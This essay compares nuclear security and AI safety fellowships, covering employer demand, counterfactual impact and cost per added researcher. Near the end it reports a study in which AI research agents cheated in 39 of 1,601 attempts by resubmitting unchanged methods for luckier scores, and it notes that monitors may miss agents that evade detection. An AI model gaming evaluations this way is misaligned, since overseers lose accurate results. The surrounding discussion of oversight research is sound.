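Nuclear scientists and engineers depend much less on foundations. NNSA (2025) renewed a $25 million grant to a group of nine universities and six national laboratories, led by the University of California, Berkeley, for research that also trains future nuclear specialists. The grant provides $5 million a year for five years, as much as Toma's estimate of the whole philanthropic gap.

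Most of the jobs open to nuclear security fellows are outside the federal government. Reporter.gr's *Δημοσιονομική κρίση στις ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report from October 2025, says NNSA has fewer than 2,000 federal employees and about 60,000 contractors, or at least 30 contractors for each federal employee. The 23 fellows NNSA hired from the class of 2023 equaled more than 1% of its federal staff. NNSA cannot absorb many such classes unless people leave, but the contractors, who run the national laboratories, have far more jobs.

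Public funding can be interrupted. During the government shutdown of October 2025, Representative Mike Rogers said that NNSA had nearly run out of emergency funds and would have to lay off 80% of its staff, up to about 1,600 people. By 27 October, an MIT researcher was discussing furloughs at the agency on CNN. Furloughs are temporary, unlike permanent job losses, but a fellow choosing between NNSA and a private employer that autumn had good reason to worry about the government's reliability.

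The administration had also fired federal employees earlier in 2025. *One Year After Unlawful Federal Firings, a New Survey Documents the Damage* (Tyagi, 2026) describes a survey of those workers as a starting point for independent research into what happened to them. The survey covers federal workers in general, so it cannot show how many nuclear specialists lost their jobs or whether agencies replaced them.

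Former officials now compete with younger people for some think tank positions. Of the 17 fellows the Council on Foreign Relations chose for 2026–27, five are civilians who it says used to work for the federal government. One of them, Gerald Brown, was a specialist on Chinese nuclear strategy at the State Department. The council doesn't say why any of them left, and its main fellowship has moved people between research and government since 1967. Still, a new PhD has little chance against someone with Brown's experience for the same position.

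Universities can reduce this uncertainty for people who have a permanent job there. Vipin Narang, the MIT center's first director, spent two and a half years at the Defense Department on leave from his professorship and then returned to MIT. A fellow without a university post who takes a government job has no guaranteed job to return to.

### Technical AI safety researchers

Technical AI fellows can look for work at companies that can pay them without foundation or congressional funding. Anthropic hired from its own first cohort of fellows, which is good evidence of demand for people it has already selected and trained. Nonprofits and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute recruit from the same group.

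Universities are hiring as well. In September, the Belfer Center (2026) introduced three new faculty members, including Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who studies AI safeguards and is an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard. Its most prominent nuclear appointment was George Perkovich, a longtime senior leader at the Carnegie Endowment, who joined as a senior fellow. Casper's faculty post is an early-career one, whereas Perkovich was already established, but the center also took in more than fifty research fellows and visiting scholars. A single announcement can't establish a trend, but it shows that technical AI safety researchers may have university jobs to consider as well as company offers.

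Pay is harder to compare. Anthropic's fellows earn far more per week than Stanton fellows at RAND, but the gap between permanent jobs in the two fields could be larger or smaller, because a salary has to be high enough to keep someone, not just to attract them for a limited time. Companies can also add shares to a salary, which nonprofits and governments cannot do, and most federal agencies pay on fixed scales that do not rise when a company offers more. A proper comparison would need advertised salaries for similar safety jobs at companies, nonprofits and government institutes in the same city and year.

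The number of trained people per vacancy is also unclear. MATS's application numbers measure how many people wanted training, not how many jobs were open afterward. Many of those people would have applied to several fellowships, and employers fill some jobs without advertising. To measure the shortage, a researcher would have to count open safety jobs and individual applicants on the same date, and record how much experience each job required.

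Companies can badly need experienced researchers while having few places for beginners. In MATS's small 2024 follow-up, some fellows had no job months after the extension. The market may have improved since, but some technical fellows may still be unable to get a company offer.

### AI policy fellows

AI policy fellows depend on many of the same employers as nuclear policy scholars. Once Horizon stops paying its fellows' salaries, they need an employer that can fund the post. A government shutdown or federal cuts can therefore reduce the jobs open to both AI and arms control specialists.

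The two groups also compete for some of the same money and places. Founders Pledge, which assessed Horizon for donors, belongs to the nuclear consortium. At the Council on Foreign Relations, three of the 17 fellows for 2026–27 plan work that explicitly involves AI. Their subjects are economic security, semiconductors and computer security, and cyber threats, so they are not strictly AI safety researchers. The Stanton is the council's only dedicated nuclear fellowship, while several of its general programs now include AI work.

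Carnegie is also funding work that combines AI and nuclear security. Its $400,000 grant for the AI–nuclear accelerator is larger than its final grant to Scoville, and it says its latest grants will support research on how AI is shaping nuclear risks. Nuclear scholars who learn about AI may find it easier to get funding. AI policy fellows could benefit from specializing in nuclear command systems, though there are probably few permanent jobs in that specialty.

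AI policy fellows have an advantage over nuclear fellows because private firms need people who understand AI rules and international competition. The MIT Security Studies Program reports that Nick Ackert, who took a master's degree there, was promoted to associate vice president on the AI team of The Asia Group, a consulting firm. AI companies also employ policy staff. A Horizon fellow who can't find a government post may therefore have a private offer, though accepting it could mean advising companies on regulation instead of helping the government write it.

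## Does cohort training transfer to a field where companies compete for the trainees?

An engineer finishing MATS probably has a much stronger outside offer, meaning the best job they could take outside the work the program wants to staff, than a nuclear historian finishing a fellowship. The engineer can look for safety work at nonprofits and companies, or for work unrelated to safety, while the historian may find only a handful of suitable vacancies in the whole field.

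Demand from companies can raise or lower R0, the share of fellows who would have stayed in the field without the fellowship. Hiring for safety teams raises R0, because more people can enter the field without a fellowship. Hiring for other work lowers it, because able people who might have tried safety research take those jobs instead. When R0 is lower, a program can have a larger effect, but it also has to retain people whom other employers want.

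### Paid time, credentials and contacts

Paid research time is worth less to someone with a good outside offer. Without a Stanton stipend, a historian between grants might have to leave research, whereas an engineer usually has to give up a good salary to become a fellow.

The engineer may lack research experience. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (January 2026), Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, said hiring managers tell MATS that they have money and a clear need for staff but find few applicants who meet their standard. He thought many people who retrain a little still can't find a job because a new researcher has to be good enough to justify a manager's time. Twelve weeks of full-time research could help an engineer reach that standard, and an ordinary software employer has no reason to pay for it. The fellowship's money matters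 less when outside offers are good, but the time for research can still matter a lot to someone changing fields.

A credential also does little for someone safety employers already want. It helps more when the person's outside offer is for a different kind of work, since a good software job shows that someone can code but not that they can choose a research question. Kidd says MATS gives fellows credibility through its selection process, a reference from a senior researcher and a paper with their name on it.

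An AI fellowship can improve the job offers it has to compete with, a drawback that a nuclear fellowship mostly lacks. A good paper on how language models work can impress a team that makes models more powerful as much as a team that makes them safer. A Stanton fellowship, by contrast, probably means little to employers outside foreign policy and academia, so it improves a fellow's prospects mainly within the field.

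Contacts depend more on the cohort than the other benefits do, and they are harder for a company to replace. Someone who takes a job gets to know colleagues in one organization, while someone in a cohort gets to know people who go on to work in many. These wider contacts matter most to people who want to start a new organization, as Hobbhahn did with Apollo Research. Kidd thinks the field badly needs founders, and MATS added a track for them in autumn 2026.

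Contacts can also bring in people who don't know the field exists. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, gives the example of Max Nadeau. He had expected human-level AI since high school but didn't know anyone was working on making it go well. In college he met people who were, and one of them offered him a job teaching on a machine-learning course at Redwood Research, with three weeks to learn the material. He planned to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The job led to an internship at Redwood and later to a post at Coefficient Giving.

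In 2023, the same grantmaking team asked a few hundred people what had most influenced their careers. Unprompted, 60% named a program the team funded among their top four influences. The respondents were already working on reducing catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the survey missed people who had gone through the same programs and then gone into other work. The results give some support to the idea that contacts change careers, but they can't show how often this happens when a fellow has a strong outside offer.

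### A second subject and a first placement

Training in a second subject is probably more valuable when outside offers are strong, provided that companies don't teach the subject themselves. An AI company will teach new engineers its own tools, but it has little reason to prepare them for jobs in Congress. Horizon's policy training therefore gives engineers something that an industry job usually would not. The training also costs them more, because they give up an industry salary while they do it.

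The SSRC-MacArthur fellows' difficulty was more likely that university departments gave them little credit for a second subject. AI safety employers may be more welcoming, at least to people who combine research with management. MATS asked 31 research leaders and hiring managers what kinds of people they needed. According to Kidd, organizations with about 10 to 30 staff most wanted people who could manage researchers and had done research themselves. A fellowship built around a single research project provides research experience but not management experience.

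Competition from companies most reduces the value of a first placement for technical fellows whom a company would have hired directly. A placement is worth more in government, because company offers don't create posts in congressional offices. But once Horizon stops paying a fellow's salary, the fellow has to choose between a public salary and a company's. Nuclear policy fellows face that choice less often, but they may also have no other way into their first job.

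The case for transferring the nuclear model is therefore weakest for programs that mainly provide a stipend and a desk. Contacts and training in a second subject remain more useful where companies compete for trainees, and the Stanton program offers less of each than MATS does or the old SSRC-MacArthur awards did.

### Fellows who join AI companies

Kidd argues that demand from employers makes training more useful. He said in the interview that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year and that FAR.AI, a nonprofit, was doubling. He added that there will always be jobs in AI safety for the best people. If these employers have vacancies they can't fill, a fellow who meets their standard adds a researcher to the field without displacing anyone. Fellows can also create jobs. In 2023, MATS acknowledged the criticism that programs like its own were training more people than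 the field had jobs for, and replied in part that some alumni's projects were attracting funding and hiring people.

Kidd has a stake in this argument, and MATS sponsors the podcast, although the host said the episode was not part of that deal. Some of what Kidd says supports his critics. He reports that people who arrive at MATS with research experience do much better there than people with less, and they are also the most likely to have found a safety job without MATS.

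Thomas-Walters suspects that the effect MATS reports may really come from whom it selects, partly because 30% of surveyed alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She also doubts that the field is short of junior researchers, citing an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Her argument applies to any employer, but especially to companies, which can afford to search for able people themselves. If they would have hired the same fellows anyway, the fellowship adds little, however quickly the fellows find work.

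MATS, which aims mainly to get people into safety careers sooner, replied that its best fellows would have gone elsewhere if they had a better option, because a fellowship pays less and carries less prestige than a permanent job at an organization such as METR. This is a fair point about the options they had when they accepted. Some might have received a good offer six months later, in which case the fellowship got them into the field six months sooner.

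A more hostile argument is that training programs help companies build dangerous systems. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a safety researcher at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic does harm on average, because safety methods can't keep up while other engineers make the models larger and connect them to more of the world. It adds that techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. The essay also quotes Oliver Habryka, who said he closed the Lightcone offices, a workspace for AI safety researchers, partly because of his worries about Anthropic. He feared that the company's plan amounted to doing a lot of capabilities research to get "a seat at the table" when AI becomes dangerous.

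Career data can show whether fellows leave safety jobs for capabilities jobs, but not whether the safety jobs themselves speed up AI, so they test only part of this argument. In MATS's 2024 survey, one respondent in 72 worked on capabilities. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who calls MATS alumni "our alumni", gives a less favorable figure from newer data: eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, or one in nine of those doing either kind of work. The commenter doesn't explain how MATS classified the roles, but the newer figure is a reason not to rely on the survey's very low one.

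Another commenter defends the programs with invented numbers. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program sends 500 people into each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 10:1 to 7:1, even though half the trainees went into capabilities. The argument holds if safety depends on that ratio. But if safety depends on how much time remains before companies build systems that nobody can control, another 500 capabilities researchers could do harm even as the ratio improves, unless they would have taken those jobs anyway.

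Kidd accepts that safety jobs can speed up AI development and says "all safety work is capabilities work." His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Researchers intended it as a safety method, but it also made chatbots useful enough to attract customers and investment. Kidd is unsure whether that work sped up AI unnecessarily, and thinks someone else would soon have developed the method. He expects market pressure to push companies to build very powerful AI anyway, so he wants safe systems that can compete with unsafe ones.

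Kidd considers a job on a company's safety team one of the results a fellowship should aim for. One Anthropic fellow, for instance, developed a method that needs only a handful of example attacks to block whole classes of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says this work was a key component of the safeguards it used when it released models under ASL-3, a stricter tier of its safety rules. An outside researcher could have published the same method but could not have built it into Anthropic's product.

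This example is good evidence that safety staff can change what a company releases, but it doesn't settle the objection about competition, because a safer product can also help the company raise money to build a more powerful one. Kidd calls the current race between companies reckless and thinks governments will have to slow it down. A funder who agrees with Habryka may prefer to pay for policy work or independent research, and should count a job at Anthropic as an outside offer even if the fellow never works on capabilities.

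Nuclear programs have a similar problem defining success. The NNSA fellowship trains some people to prevent proliferation and others to support weapons production, and both count as successes for NNSA. A foundation trying to reduce the role of nuclear weapons might count only the first group.

### What fellowships run by companies change

Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part in its fellowship since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows in past cohorts went on to work full time on AI safety at the company. Built In reports a range for the share of fellows who receive offers, with a maximum of half. If at most half of the fellows in those cohorts received offers, at least 70% of those who did accepted.

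A program run by an employer gives fellows paid research time, a reference from people who can make a job offer, and a long trial of the job. An independent program can't easily match this for someone who already wants to work at Anthropic, but it can introduce fellows to many employers and let them study questions that no company would choose to fund.

The added effect of Anthropic's program is hard to estimate because the company could have hired some of the fellows directly. But it says physicists, mathematicians and cybersecurity specialists have done well as fellows, so the program may also be reaching people the company would have rejected for a permanent job. Anthropic has also supported other fellows in working on safety elsewhere, though it doesn't say how many.

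The program also has tracks outside safety, which USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) still lists for the cohort starting in January 2027. An engineer who might have joined MATS could apply for one of these instead, so for a donor who wants more safety researchers, the company's fellowship can be a competing offer.

A donor who pays for a talented engineer to learn safety research may add little if a company such as Anthropic would pay for it anyway. The money could do more if it funded government placements, nonprofits or research on topics outside the companies' priorities.

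### The cost of one additional person

Suppose a fellowship pays each fellow $113,000, close to the $110,000 that RAND pays a postdoctoral Stanton fellow for a year and the $111,360 that a winter 2027 MATS fellow would receive over the main program and a twelve-month extension. A group of 100 fellows would cost $11.3 million in pay. The retention figures below are invented.

| Invented example, 100 fellows | Few employers | Many companies hiring for safety |
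|---|---|---|
| Would have stayed in the field anyway | 30 | 75 |
| Stay in the field after the fellowship | 70 | 85 |
| Added effect | 40 points | 10 points |
| Pay per additional person in the field | $282,500 | $1.13 million |

The program in the field with many companies keeps more of its fellows but costs four times as much per additional person. These costs exclude overhead such as staff, offices, housing and computing. If overhead doubled the cost of both programs, the cost per additional person would rise to $2.26 million in the field with many companies and $565,000 in the other.

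This comparison undervalues a program that mainly gets people into the field sooner. Suppose each additional person works in the field for ten years, and each person who would have stayed anyway starts six months earlier. The program with few employers then adds 415 years of work at a cost of about $27,000 per year added, and the other program adds 137.5 years at about $82,000 per year added. The cost ratio falls from 4:1 to about 3:1.

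The ratio falls further for a donor who thinks that only the next three years matter. Each additional person then provides three years of work, but the six months saved by the others are worth as much as before. The totals become 135 years and 67.5 years, a ratio of two to one. MATS's emphasis on speed is therefore consistent with its forecast that human-level AI will arrive soon. A donor who expects a slower transition should care more about whether fellows would have entered the field at all.

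A shorter program can be worth funding even if its effect is smaller. Twelve weeks at MATS cost $19,200 in stipend, so a 10-point effect would cost $192,000 per additional person. Before overhead, that is less than the longer fellowship would cost per additional person with a 40-point effect. Where R0 is high, a funder has good reason to keep the first stage short and pay for more time only when a fellow clearly needs it.

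### AI agents that do research

All these estimates assume that employers will still want the people a fellowship trains. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could do part of a safety researcher's job. Chen was in the Anthropic Fellows Program.

The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to fix ten known problems in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and received a score on several public benchmarks. They then shared their results and tried again. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

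For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. They had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, not counting the processors the agents used for training. A researcher who worked all eight hours would cost $1,200.

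The contest favored the agents because they could learn from each result, while the human researchers had to submit an idea without testing it. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

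Even so, the result matters for training programs because the human researchers were more experienced than many new fellows. The agents also succeeded with a larger model. In a separate test, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised the model's score on an audit of the same ten problems to 65%. The version Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%.

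The main counterargument appeared three months before the August study. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that many alignment research tasks have no clear test of success. Agents could produce convincing work on such a task with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and developers would then be confident that an unsafe system was safe. Chen and colleagues accept this limit and say their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

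The study's monitoring shows why AI agents' work has to be checked. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Other AI systems did the monitoring, so the need for checking won't necessarily create jobs for people. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitors might miss more cheating by agents that were.

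AI agents seem most likely to replace fellows who run experiments toward a goal that someone else has defined. Their work is close to that of the people Kidd calls iterators, who develop existing research agendas through experiments and make up most current hires. Kidd expects more demand within a year or two for people who can manage researchers and AI systems. He also says that some companies now let applicants use AI in coding interviews because they will use it all the time on the job.

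One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* guesses that half the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability, and would already spend less on recruiting beginners. Another replies that people in AI safety do most of their good by helping others understand the risks, and that newcomers can use AI to make up for inexperience. The first commenter agrees that the worry applies much less to policy and communications. The grantmaker who wrote the essay adds that many people begin useful work within a year, which would leave time for most training to be useful.

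The August study measured the quality of research ideas, not hiring. Cheaper experiments could mean an employer needs fewer junior researchers, or they could make so many more projects worthwhile that it hires more people to direct them. If companies stop hiring beginners, fellowships may matter more as a place to gain experience, because somebody will still have to learn to judge research that has no benchmark. But fellows who spend twelve weeks improving a benchmark score would get little practice at that.
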